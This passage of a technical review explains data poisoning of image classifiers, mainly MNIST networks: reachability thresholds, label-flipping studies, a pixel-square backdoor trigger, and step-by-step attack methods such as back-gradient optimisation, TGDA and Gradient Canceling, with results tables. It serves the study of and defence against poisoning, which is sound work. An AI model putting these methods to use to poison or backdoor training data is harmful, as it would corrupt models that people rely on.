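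Their own 2022 poisoning attack lowered the same CNN's accuracy by only 1.11 points at a poison fraction of 3%, even though it moved the weights further, by a relative distance of 0.74. The poison could therefore change the weights a great deal, but in a direction that hardly affected accuracy.

Corrupting the weights directly does not measure the worst possible damage. In the same experiments, random changes with a nominal relative size of only 0.1 lowered the CNN's accuracy by 27.13 points, more than changes of size 0.5 in the supposedly harmful direction. Direct corruption still shows that some very bad weights are no further from the clean weights than the poisoned ones were.

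For the weights that lowered accuracy by 24.78 points, Lu and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.98, or almost as many poisoned images as clean ones. They used the two-class constant because it predicted their results better. The ten-class constant, which their proof supports for MNIST, would give about 0.25. A poison fraction of 3% is far below either figure, so it cannot produce these exact weights. Their Gradient Canceling attack, which searches for images that come as close as possible to satisfying the condition, still lowered the CNN's accuracy by 9.55 points at 3%, evidently because training reached other harmful weights.

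Rescaling the target weights can lower the threshold without reducing the damage. When Lu and colleagues halved the CNN's target weights, the threshold fell from 0.98 to 0.42 and the target's accuracy stayed the same. An attacker who cares only about accuracy can therefore choose the less confident target.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, applied the threshold to attacks on single test images. They take one gradient step from the clean weights, just large enough to give the image the attacker's label, then calculate the threshold for the resulting weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this threshold helped to predict which wrong label would be easiest to induce for a given image. It is useful for ranking the labels, but it is not a reliable lower bound on the poison an attack needs, because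 other weights might produce the same error with less.

The amount of poison needed also depends on when the attacker can prepare it. Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker see the current weights and prepare new poison at every training step, as an attacker who submits gradients can. With this access, as little as 1% poison reduced a CIFAR-10 network to random guessing. The result does not carry over to a fixed training set, where the attacker has to prepare all the images in advance. But it shows that poisoned images can do severe damage even though they can produce only a limited range of gradients.

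### Datasets that resist poisoning

The threshold depends on the gradient computed on the clean data, and some datasets are much easier to poison than others. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that three properties matter for linear classifiers: the distance between the classes, the spread within each class and how extreme a poisoned input can be.

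The classifier on the number line illustrates the first two. Poisoning raised its error from 2.3% to 6.2%. If the class means had been 1 and 7 instead of 2 and 6, the same shift of the boundary would have raised the error from 0.13% to only 0.76%, because far fewer inputs lie near the boundary. Suya and colleagues derived the effect of the best possible attack on a simplified linear classifier for two normally distributed classes. That attack places all its poison at the two ends of the permitted range and gives each point the label of the class on the opposite side.

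For images, they measured the same quantities along the clean classifier's weight vector. Separation is the distance between the projected class means, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and reach is the width of the range open to poisoned inputs. They ran four leading attacks at a poison fraction of 3% against a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to keep a margin between the classes. The table gives the largest increase in error from any attack. Enron is a collection of emails for spam detection, and the filtered version leaves out the 3% of points near the clean classifier's boundary.

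| Data | Clean error (%) | Increase (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The same amount of poisoned data did more than twice as much damage to a classifier separating fours from nines as to one separating sixes from nines, which look less alike. Low error on clean data does not protect a classifier, as the filtered Enron data show. Poisoning raised the error on Enron to 34.8%, almost twelve times the share of data that was poisoned. Kearns and Li's guarantee would limit the error to about four times that share, but it applies only if some rule fits the clean data perfectly and the learner minimises the number of errors. An SVM instead minimises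 a loss that grows with a misclassified point's distance from the boundary, so a few extreme points can have a large effect.

Suya and colleagues also proved an upper limit for linear classifiers with losses of this kind. The error after the best possible attack is at most

L(clean) + ρ · ℓ(reach),

where L(clean) is the clean classifier's average loss and ℓ is the loss on one example. For an SVM, ignoring the penalty on large weights, ℓ(reach) is 1 + reach. With a clean loss of 0.02, a reach of 10 and ρ = 3%, the limit is 0.02 + 0.03 × 11 = 0.35, or an error of 35%. This is a real guarantee but often a loose one. The ratios in the table cannot give the actual damage, and Suya and colleagues stress that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. The attacks they tested may also fall short of the best possible.

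The theory connects to networks through the features they learn. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from networks of varying quality. Better features separated the classes more clearly, and the drop in damage from poisoning closely tracked this improvement. But the networks that supplied the features were trained on clean data. When a CNN trains from scratch on a poisoned set, the poison also affects the features, and Suya and colleagues have only preliminary results for networks.

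### Recent theory and a particular CNN

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around the clean minimum, poisoning a small share λ of the data moves the weights by an amount proportional to λ and generally raises the clean loss in proportion to λ². In a model with one weight w, let the clean loss be ½hw² and let g be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned data at w = 0. The minimum moves to about −λg/h, and the clean loss rises by about λ²g²/(2h), so halving λ would cut the rise to about a quarter.

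A ReLU network does not meet these conditions. Doubling a filter's weights and bias and halving the weights that read its output leaves every prediction unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. Halder and colleagues also found that damage to language models followed powers of λ other than 2. To explain this, they analysed a linear regression on data with many extreme values, in which the learner cuts off values above a limit tuned to the amount of poison. Under the square law, reducing the poison to a hundredth would divide the damage by 10,000. In one version of their model, it divides the damage by 1,000 if training data are ample, but only by about 22 if the number of weights grows in step with the data. Using the square law to extrapolate from a large poison fraction to a small one can therefore badly underestimate the harm.

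More weights can also help the attacker. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves that, for linear and logistic regression with training rules meant to limit the influence of outliers, an attacker can make any chosen weights a zero-gradient point if the model has at least 169/ρ² weights. At ρ = 3%, that is about 188,000 weights, fewer than the BadNets network has. But the main theorem assumes features with no preferred direction and requires more than 14 billion clean examples for that many weights, so it does not apply to MNIST. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives conditions under which one poisoned example is enough to create a backdoor.

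Anyone with the clean data can calculate τ for chosen weights of a particular CNN without training anything, and so rule out those exact weights at poison fractions below τ. Ruling out a ten-point accuracy drop would require a threshold above ρ for every set of weights that causes such a drop, and Lu and colleagues concede that checking a very broad set may be computationally infeasible. Some defences avoid this problem by changing how the classifier trains so that they can certify individual predictions. For an ordinary CNN, the main evidence comes from experiments, which can show that a poison fraction is enough but not that it is too small, since better-chosen images might succeed where an attack failed.

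## Experiments with wrong labels

The simplest causative attack changes only the labels of the training images. One dishonest person among the many who label a large dataset could carry it out. On MNIST, convolutional networks withstand huge numbers of random wrong labels, but an attacker who chooses the wrong labels carefully can do much more damage.

### How experimenters corrupt labels

Some experimenters pick wrong labels at random, so a mislabelled 3 may become any other digit. Others apply a fixed rule, such as changing every mislabelled 3 to an 8. The most harmful design uses an optimiser to search for the wrong labels that most damage the trained classifier.

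Experiments also differ in whether they replace correct labels or add mislabelled images. Replacing 20% of MNIST's 60,000 labels leaves 48,000 correct examples, so the poison fraction ρ is 12,000/48,000, or 25%. Adding mislabelled copies keeps all 60,000 correct examples. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that losing correct examples does more harm than adding mislabelled ones.

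Experimenters choose random labels in two ways. Some draw each corrupted label from the nine wrong digits. Others draw it from all ten, so about a tenth of the "noisy" labels are correct by chance.

### Why the most common label wins

Suppose the network cannot tell apart a group of training images, all of them threes. Let q(c) be the share of them labeled c, and p(c) the probability the network gives to c. Averaged over the group, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class c is p(c) − q(c), which is zero for every class when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies. The network's answer is then the most common label, even if most of the labels are wrong.

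The table shows what happens to the labels of MNIST's 6,000 or so threes when an experimenter replaces a given share of them.

| Labels replaced | Still labelled 3 | Each wrong digit, if errors are random | Labelled 8, if every error is an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 133 | 1,200 |
| 45% | 3,300 | 300 | 2,700 |
| 60% | 2,400 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 533 | 4,800 |
| 90% | 600 | 600 | 5,400 |

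If a share r of a digit's labels is replaced at random with the other nine digits, the correct label remains the most common as long as 1 − r > r/9, which holds for r below 90%. If the replacements are all the same digit, that digit becomes the most common label once r exceeds 50%.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version for K classes. If a classifier learns the true label frequencies as its training data grows without limit, random label errors at any rate below (K − 1)/K do not reduce its accuracy in that limit. Their CNNs on MNIST, which has ten classes, lost accuracy only slowly as the error rate rose towards the 90% limit. When they instead changed labels to the next digit up (with 9 becoming 0), the limit was 50%, and the CNNs again tolerated error rates close to it. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes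 a similar pattern in a system that several parties train jointly, where relabelling circles as donuts had little effect unless the attacker relabelled most of the circles.

Wrong labels change a classifier's prediction more easily when the image is ambiguous. Suppose writers intend a certain shape as a 3 in 60% of cases and as an 8 in 40%. Relabelling 20% of the threes as eights leaves only 48% of these shapes labelled 3, so 8 becomes the more common label. Human labellers also make more mistakes on ambiguous images. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), this makes their errors harder for a network to overcome than artificial errors at the same rate. Even careless mislabelling can therefore do more harm than experiments with random labels suggest.

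### A hundred random labels for every clean one

Rolnick and colleagues tested how far this resistance extends. For each clean MNIST image, they added up to 100 copies of training images with labels drawn at random from all ten digits. At 100 copies per clean image, an average of 11 in every 101 labels are correct, and each wrong digit accounts for 10. A four-layer convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40%.

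The network learns from such data because random errors mostly cancel out. With 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one, a batch of 128 contains on average only 1.3 clean images. The randomly labelled images pull the weights in conflicting directions, while the small surplus of correct labels pulls them consistently in one direction. In line with this explanation, larger batches made the network more robust. When Rolnick and colleagues replaced the random labels with their average effect on the loss, which simulates an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

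The network also needs enough clean data to learn from the surplus. It took about 2,000 clean images to reach 90% accuracy with 10 random labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with 50.

In another test, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, some wrong digits were more common than others among the noisy labels. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one, as the calculation above predicts.

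The experimenters kept every clean example and reported the best result from several learning rates at each noise level, both of which helped the network. They also assumed that the labelling errors were random, not chosen by an adversary, so the 91% is evidence of resistance only to careless labelling.

### Small doses and simpler classifiers

Lu and colleagues compared their own attack with a baseline that added mislabelled images at a poison fraction of 3%, changing each label y to 10 − y. Taken literally, this rule swaps 1 with 9, 2 with 8 and so on, leaves fives correctly labelled, and gives zeros the invalid label 10.

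The accuracy drop was 0.01 percentage points for the CNN, 0.05 for a fully connected network and 1.52 for logistic regression. The CNN's drop amounts to one extra error, which is well within chance. Each digit had about 4,200 clean training images and about 126 mislabelled ones, so the wrong labels were far from a majority. Logistic regression was also trained on mostly correct labels, but a linear classifier cannot match the label frequencies of every kind of image separately, so a wrong label on one image can change its predictions on many others.

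Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested three classical models: logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. They did not test a CNN. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from MNIST, and the same number of each from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. They replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones.

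The experiments also tested a backdoor at the same three rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Some training images were stamped with a white 3 by 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner and relabelled as class 0. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images from other classes that the model assigned to class 0. Each group of three figures in the table gives the results at the three rates in ascending order, and a negative drop means that accuracy rose.

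| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from wrong labels (points) | Drop from backdoor (points) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.56 / 98.89 / 98.84 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00 | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.61 / 99.56 / 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
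| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.67 / 98.83 / 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65 | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.28 / 99.50 / 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.22 / 100 / 100 |

Wrong labels clearly hurt the two linear models and barely affected the random forest. The forest's largest drop on MNIST, 0.75 points, amounts to 15 test images. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so differences this small may be due to chance.

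The backdoor succeeded almost every time, even at 5%, and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The majority calculation helps to explain the contrast with random wrong labels, which are a small minority among ordinary sevens or threes. Hardly any clean digit has a white square in the corner, so nearly all the training images with one carry the attacker's label. The random forest, which resisted wrong labels best, learned the backdoor perfectly on MNIST.

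### Late memorisation and early stopping

The majority calculation assumes that the network cannot distinguish mislabelled threes from correctly labelled ones. With enough training, however, a large network can use the small details unique to each image to memorise individual labels.

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. At the start of training, the network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. Each correctly labelled image pushes the score of the correct digit up with a derivative of 0.9, and each mislabelled image pushes it down with a derivative of 0.1. Weighted by their shares, these are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the correct labels dominate. When the probability of the correct digit reaches 0.8, both weighted values are 0.16 and cancel. A network that could not distinguish the mislabelled images from other images of the same digit would stop there, still predicting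 the correct digit. A flexible network lowers its loss further by fitting the mislabelled images individually. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that even a linear model with many inputs can learn the correct labels first and then memorize the wrong ones.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) observed the effect on MNIST in *Co-teaching*. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and trained a nine-layer CNN for 200 epochs. Its test accuracy rose to a very high level and then gradually fell. The table compares the final accuracy with two simple predictions. The first assumes that the network always gives the most common label among similar training images. The second assumes that it copies the label of a single similar training image, so its accuracy equals the share of correct labels.

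| Labels replaced | Most common label wins | Copy one similar image | Final accuracy of the CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | near 100% | 80% | 94.05% |
| 50%, random | near 100% | 50% | 66.05% |
| 45%, each digit to the next | near 100% | 55% | 56.52% |

The CNN's result fell between the two predictions when the errors were random, but was hardly better than copying when they followed the fixed rule. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes a similar result for CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into animals and objects. After the experimenters labelled 30% of the training cats as objects, a network that had fitted every training label classified about 30% of the test cats as objects. It classified other animals almost as well as before. A fixed rule can therefore seriously reduce accuracy on one class while overall accuracy changes little.

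Early stopping ends training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, ideally before the network has memorised many wrong labels. It requires validation labels that the attacker has not corrupted. In *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023), a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random peaked at 79.9% accuracy and finished at 64.8%, so stopping at the peak would have preserved 15.1 percentage points.

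Early stopping is not always necessary, though. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on a training set in which 20% of the images were cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse late in training, but large, deep convolutional networks did best after fitting all the random labels. The same pattern appeared when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars.

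Networks do not always learn the correct labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that a three-layer network trained on MNIST fitted the wrong labels earlier when each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch.

### Labels chosen by an optimiser

A skilled attacker would choose which labels to flip rather than flip them at random. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, treat this choice as a bilevel problem, an optimisation that contains another one. The attacker picks the flips that maximise the validation loss of a classifier that the victim trains on the flipped labels.

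There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 of 100 training labels to flip, so Paudice and colleagues used a greedy search. Their program flips one label, retrains the classifier, measures the validation loss and restores the label. After trying every image, it keeps the most harmful flip and repeats the process with the remaining images. Choosing 20 flips this way takes 1,810 training runs. On ones and sevens from MNIST, the flips multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 6. The same search on the full MNIST training set would take tens of thousands of training runs for each flip, which is impractical for a CNN.

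Zhang and colleagues found a method for deep networks that needs less computation. They trained a network on the correct labels for 120 epochs and recorded which labels it gave the lowest probability for each image. They then assigned these labels to the images for which they were least probable. The errors tended to form clusters far from the boundaries between classes. The next table compares these errors with random ones on CIFAR-10. "Best" is the highest test accuracy in any epoch, so it slightly overstates what early stopping could achieve in practice.

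| Labels replaced | Random: best (%) | Random: final (%) | Optimised: best (%) | Optimised: final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| 40% | 79.9 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 55.7 |
| 60% | 69.8 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| 80% | 43.0 | 17.2 | 17.8 | 13.4 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, stopping training at the best moment would recover 15 points of accuracy if the errors were random but only 3 if they were optimised. The network fits the optimised errors before the correct labels, so it has no early period of high accuracy. Even its best accuracy is slightly below the share of correct labels.

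Wrong labels concentrated on a group of similar images can outnumber the correct labels for that group even when they make up a small fraction of the training set. If 300 of MNIST's 6,000 sevens had a crossbar, an attacker could make 1 the most common label for crossed sevens by relabeling 151 of them, only 0.25% of all the training labels. The same 151 changes spread randomly over all the sevens would affect only about eight crossed ones. How often a CNN trained on the concentrated wrong labels would classify crossed sevens as ones depends on how distinctly it represents crossed sevens.

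Zhang and colleagues report similar results on MNIST, but the lowest rate in their CIFAR-10 tests was 20%, far above the 3% in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. The tests therefore do not show how much a few well-chosen labels could harm a CNN if the attacker cannot also alter the images.

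## Experiments that add optimised images to lower overall accuracy

Mislabelled copies of ordinary digits cause a CNN to make about one extra error in 10,000 when the poison fraction is 3%. An attacker who can also change the pixels has many more options, since each added image has 784 adjustable values. In experiments on MNIST CNNs, such attacks have lowered accuracy by 0 to about 20 percentage points at poison fractions of up to 10%. The size of the drop depends on the attack, the amount of poison and how the experimenters measure it.

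### The bilevel problem and its gradient

Let V be a set of clean validation images that the attacker holds, and let F be the victim's training loss on the clean and poisoned images together. The attacker chooses the poisoned images P to

maximise L(V, ŵ), where ŵ = arg min over w of F(P, w).

Optimising the added images is a bilevel problem, like the search for the most harmful label flips. To evaluate one set of poisoned images exactly, the attacker has to train a network. Testing a small change to each pixel separately would take 784 training runs for one step on one image, so attackers look for a gradient instead.

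A poisoned image x does not appear in L(V, ŵ) directly. It affects the validation loss only through the weights, so the chain rule gives

∇ₓL(V, ŵ) = (∂ŵ/∂x)ᵀ ∇_w L(V, ŵ).

Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, supplies the last factor. The difficult part is ∂ŵ/∂x, which describes how each trained weight would shift if a pixel changed. To find it, the attacker uses the fact that the gradient of the training loss is zero when training has finished:

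∇_w F(x, ŵ) = 0.

This must stay true as x changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to x is also zero:

∇ₓ∇_w F + H · ∂ŵ/∂x = 0.

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights. Solving for ∂ŵ/∂x and substituting it into the chain rule gives

∇ₓL(V, ŵ) = −(∇ₓ∇_w F)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_w L(V, ŵ).

The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature of the training loss. A poisoned image can move the weights much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

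A model with one weight makes this concrete. Suppose the victim estimates an average from nine clean values at 0 and one poisoned value x, by minimising

F = ½ · 9w² + ½(w − x)².

The second derivative with respect to w is 10 and the mixed derivative is −1, so ∂ŵ/∂x = 1/10. This is correct, because the average of the ten values is x/10.

The Hessian of a model with p weights has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. The CNN that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has more than 450,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 200 billion entries and would fill 810 gigabytes at four bytes each. The attacker would have to recompute the Hessian after every change to the poison.

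There is a way to avoid storing the matrix. The attacker needs only the vector v that solves Hv = ∇_w L(V, ŵ), and a method called conjugate gradient can find it from repeated products of H with a vector. Each product requires only two gradients of the training loss:

Hq ≈ [∇_w F(w + hq) − ∇_w F(w)] / h, for a small number h.

But the formula still assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that network training usually stops well before that, which can make the gradient computed with the formula inaccurate.

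### One poisoned digit against a support vector machine

The first attacks of this kind targeted classifiers that kept the calculation manageable. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked linear SVMs that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. They trained each SVM on 100 MNIST images and gave the attacker 500 validation images.

An SVM's solution depends only on its support vectors, the training points that lie on the edge of the margin or violate it. To calculate how the solution shifts as the poisoned image changes, the attacker inverts only a small matrix with one row for each point on the edge, plus one extra row. The calculation holds as long as no training point enters or leaves the edge, so the attacker moves the image in small steps and updates the SVM after each one.

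For the first pair, the attack started with a 7 labelled as a 1. As the attack changed the pixels, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1. In the 9-versus-8 attack, the lower part of a mislabelled 9 became rounder, like that of an 8.

In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, adding one optimised image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image that each attack started from did much less harm. Averaged over many random training sets, the error rose steadily as they added more images, though results varied widely between sets.

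An error of 15% is a strong result for an attacker who controls 1% of the data, but the training set had only 100 images. A linear classifier of MNIST digits has 784 weights and a bias, so 100 images leave many combinations of these weights almost undetermined. The Hessian formula may explain why a single image could then have a large effect.

### Running the training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted the approach to neural networks by dropping the assumption that training has finished. Their method, back-gradient optimisation, treats training as a fixed number of gradient descent steps and calculates how the poisoned image affected each one. It optimises one image at a time and keeps that image's label fixed.

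1. Train the network for T steps, using w ← w − η∇_w F(x, w), and keep only the final weights.
2. Set a vector b to the gradient of the validation loss at those weights. Set a second vector, a, to zero. It will accumulate the effect of the poisoned pixels.
3. Go back one training step. Subtract η(∇ₓ∇_w F)ᵀb from a, then subtract ηHb from b.
4. Recover the previous weights approximately by adding η∇_w F to the current ones.
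5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all T steps have been reversed. The vector a is now the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned image.
6. Move the image along this gradient, return any forbidden pixel values to the permitted range and train again. Stop when the validation loss no longer rises appreciably.

Step 3 needs only Hessian-vector products, so the program doesn't store or invert the Hessian. Step 4 saves memory because the program would otherwise have to store a copy of all the weights for every training step. The recovery is approximate because the program calculates the gradient at the later weights, while the original training step used the earlier ones.

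In the one-weight example, suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and b starts at 1. Each step back adds 0.05b to a and halves b. The contributions are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.097 after five steps and approach the exact answer of 0.1. Later training steps partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones, so the last steps contribute the most and a short run can give a good estimate.

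The method worked well against logistic regression on all ten digits. With 1,000 training images, 60 poisoned ones almost doubled the error, a far larger increase than the same number of random label flips caused. In a second test, the attacker wanted eights to be read as threes. Poisoning less than 4% of the training set raised the error on eights from about 20% to 50%, while the error on threes rose only slightly.

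In the much smaller CNN test, the network learned to distinguish only the digits 1, 5 and 6 from 1,000 training images, to which the attacker added 10 poisoned ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues made two passes over the poisoned images, adjusting each in turn, and repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data. They found no significant rise in the CNN's error. Under the same conditions, the attack raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to only 2.1%.

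They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, at least to such small amounts of poison. The result could also simply mean that their search failed to find good images. The poisoned digits for the CNN looked the same as the originals, so the optimiser had hardly changed them. The same attack did harm a small fully connected network in a spam-filtering test with 100 training emails, raising its error to as much as 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of the data.

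### Producing all the poison at once

Optimising images one at a time becomes very slow on the full MNIST dataset. A poison fraction of 3% means 1,260 poisoned images, and every change to one of them requires more training. Lu and colleagues estimated that the back-gradient attack on their CNN would take 2,153 hours in total, or about 90 days.

The 2022 attack Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the poison. The generator takes an ordinary training image with its label and outputs an altered image. The attacker keeps the original label, so these are meant to be clean-label poisons. Before the attack, the generator learns to reproduce its input, so the first poisoned images look like normal digits.

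The attack then alternates between updating the generator and training a copy of the victim. The generator takes one step to raise the validation loss, using the inverse-Hessian formula and conjugate gradient to estimate how the victim's weights would change. The copy then takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned images. The gradient is called "total" because it includes the poison's indirect effect on the loss through the victim's weights. The attacker updates the generator's weights instead of individual images, so the running time does not grow with the amount of poison.

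To measure the damage, Lu and colleagues discarded the copy and trained a new CNN from scratch. Its accuracy was 1.11 points lower than the clean network's, with a spread of 0.01 points across three runs. The clean network made 87 errors, and the poisoned one made 111 more. The attack took 75 hours.

Lu and colleagues also tested variations of the attack. Without the generator's initial training, the CNN's accuracy fell by 0.41 points. When the victim moved first in each round, it fell by 0.47 points. With a simpler objective, in which the attacker maximises the victim's training loss instead of the validation loss, accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

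The older Min-max attack also uses this simpler objective and gave the same result. The objective's weakness is that a flexible network can have a high loss on the poisoned images and still classify clean ones correctly. The CNN's errors fell from 87 to 45, so the difficult images may even have served as useful extra training data.

An improved version of Min-max searches for images that have a low loss under a set of bad target weights. It gets those weights by training on many wrong labels, which works for linear models. But the CNN lost only 0.07 points of accuracy when trained on as many mislabelled images as clean ones, so this step did not produce bad weights for the method to use as a target.

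### Choosing the weights first

In 2023, Lu and colleagues found a better source of target weights. They took the directly edited weights described earlier and looked for poison that would lead training to similar ones. Their Gradient Canceling attack holds the target weights w fixed and adjusts the poisoned images to minimise

½ ‖g(clean; w) + ρ · g(poison; w)‖².

This is the reachability condition expressed as a quantity to minimise. Below the threshold τ, that quantity cannot reach zero, but training may still end at harmful weights.

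The attack starts with a random sample of clean images. It computes their average gradient at the target weights and adds ρ times this to the clean gradient to get r. It then changes each image in the direction that shrinks r fastest, which requires the mixed derivative ∇ₓ∇_w ℓ but not the inverse Hessian. It repeats this 1,000 times without changing the labels. Because the target weights stay fixed, the attacker needs to train the victim only before the search, to obtain the target, and afterwards, to check the result.

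The next table compares the attacks on full MNIST, using a CNN with a clean accuracy of 99.13%. Gradient matching is an attack originally designed for single test images. It tries to match the poison's gradient to one that would raise the clean loss, in direction but not in size. "Clipped" means Lu and colleagues limited the poisoned pixels to the range found in clean data. Negative numbers are gains in accuracy, and dashes mark values the two papers do not state as numbers.

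| Attack | Drop at ρ = 3% (points) | Drop at ρ = 10% | Drop at ρ = 100% | Hours to make the poison at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | −0.42 | – | – | 63 |
| Improved Min-max | 0.06 | – | – | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 0.09 | – | – | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 | 75 |
| Gradient matching | 2.01 | 3.80 | 6.94 | – |
| Gradient Canceling | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | – |
| Gradient Canceling, clipped | 5.87 | 12.50 | 13.32 | – |

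With 3% poisoned data, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by more than eight times as much as TGDA and about a hundred times as much as the back-gradient attack. The CNN was the same in each case, so the earlier small drops were due more to weak attacks than to a resilient network.

Much of the improvement came from the choice of target. When Lu and colleagues gave Gradient Canceling the weights produced by a TGDA attack as its target, it lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.98 points at 3% and 2.10 points at 10%. Halving the original target weights, which lowers the threshold, raised the drop at 3% from 9.55 to 12.03 points, so the largest figure in the table for 3% is not an upper limit.

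Adding more poison had a diminishing effect. The target weights were 24.78 points less accurate than the clean network, so an attack that reproduced them exactly could not lower accuracy by more than that. With 10% poison, the unclipped attack had already caused four fifths of that drop.

### How the measurement affects the result

Lu and colleagues ran the SVM and back-gradient attacks on ones and sevens with training sets of different sizes, keeping the poison fraction at 3%. Both attacks became less effective as the training sets grew. This helps to explain how one image could severely reduce the accuracy of an SVM trained on 100 digits, while 1,260 images made by the back-gradient attack caused only nine extra errors in a CNN. Small experiments also understate the work an attack requires, because 3% of 1,000 images is only 30.

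Experiments also differ in whether they retrain the victim or only update it. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017) updated a trained network with a gradient step on a poisoned image, measured its loss on normal images, and used the result to improve the poison. Their MNIST victim was a two-layer feed-forward network, not a CNN. Their faster method used a generator, as TGDA later did. It produced poison up to 239 times as fast as a pixel-by-pixel search, but the poison did slightly less damage.

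Damage after such an update can be much greater than after retraining, because no clean images pull the weights back. In the one-weight example with a poisoned value of 1, training on all ten values gives a weight of 0.1. If a victim starts at the clean solution of 0 and takes 20 steps on the poisoned value alone, with a learning rate of 0.05, the weight reaches 0.64 and is still rising.

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Zhao and Lao study poisoning during model updates because many developers start from a pre-trained network. The models they attack, which include LeNet-5 on MNIST, continue training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

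One of Zhao and Lao's attacks is meant to make the network assign every image to a single class, such as 4. The attacker takes an image from another class, say a 7, changes its pixels to raise the network's score for 7 and lower its score for 4, and then labels it as a 4. They reason that a network trained to classify such a clear 7 as a 4 will expand the region it assigns to fours. In the SVM attack, by contrast, the mislabelled 7 came to look more like its false label. The method needs no bilevel optimisation, but results from an updated network do not show how the same images would affect one trained from scratch.

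Poison designed without accounting for retraining can have almost no effect. When Lu and colleagues ran TGDA without training the copy of the victim during the attack, the resulting images lowered the accuracy of a retrained fully connected network by 0.02 points, compared with 1.50 points for the standard attack.

Most of these experiments also give the attacker a lot of information. TGDA and Gradient Canceling assume that the attacker has the clean training set and knows the victim's architecture and training method. To test the second assumption, Lu and colleagues trained different types of victim on the same TGDA poison. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at a poison fraction of 3%.

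| Network for which the attacker designed the poison | Victim: logistic regression | Victim: fully connected network | Victim: CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
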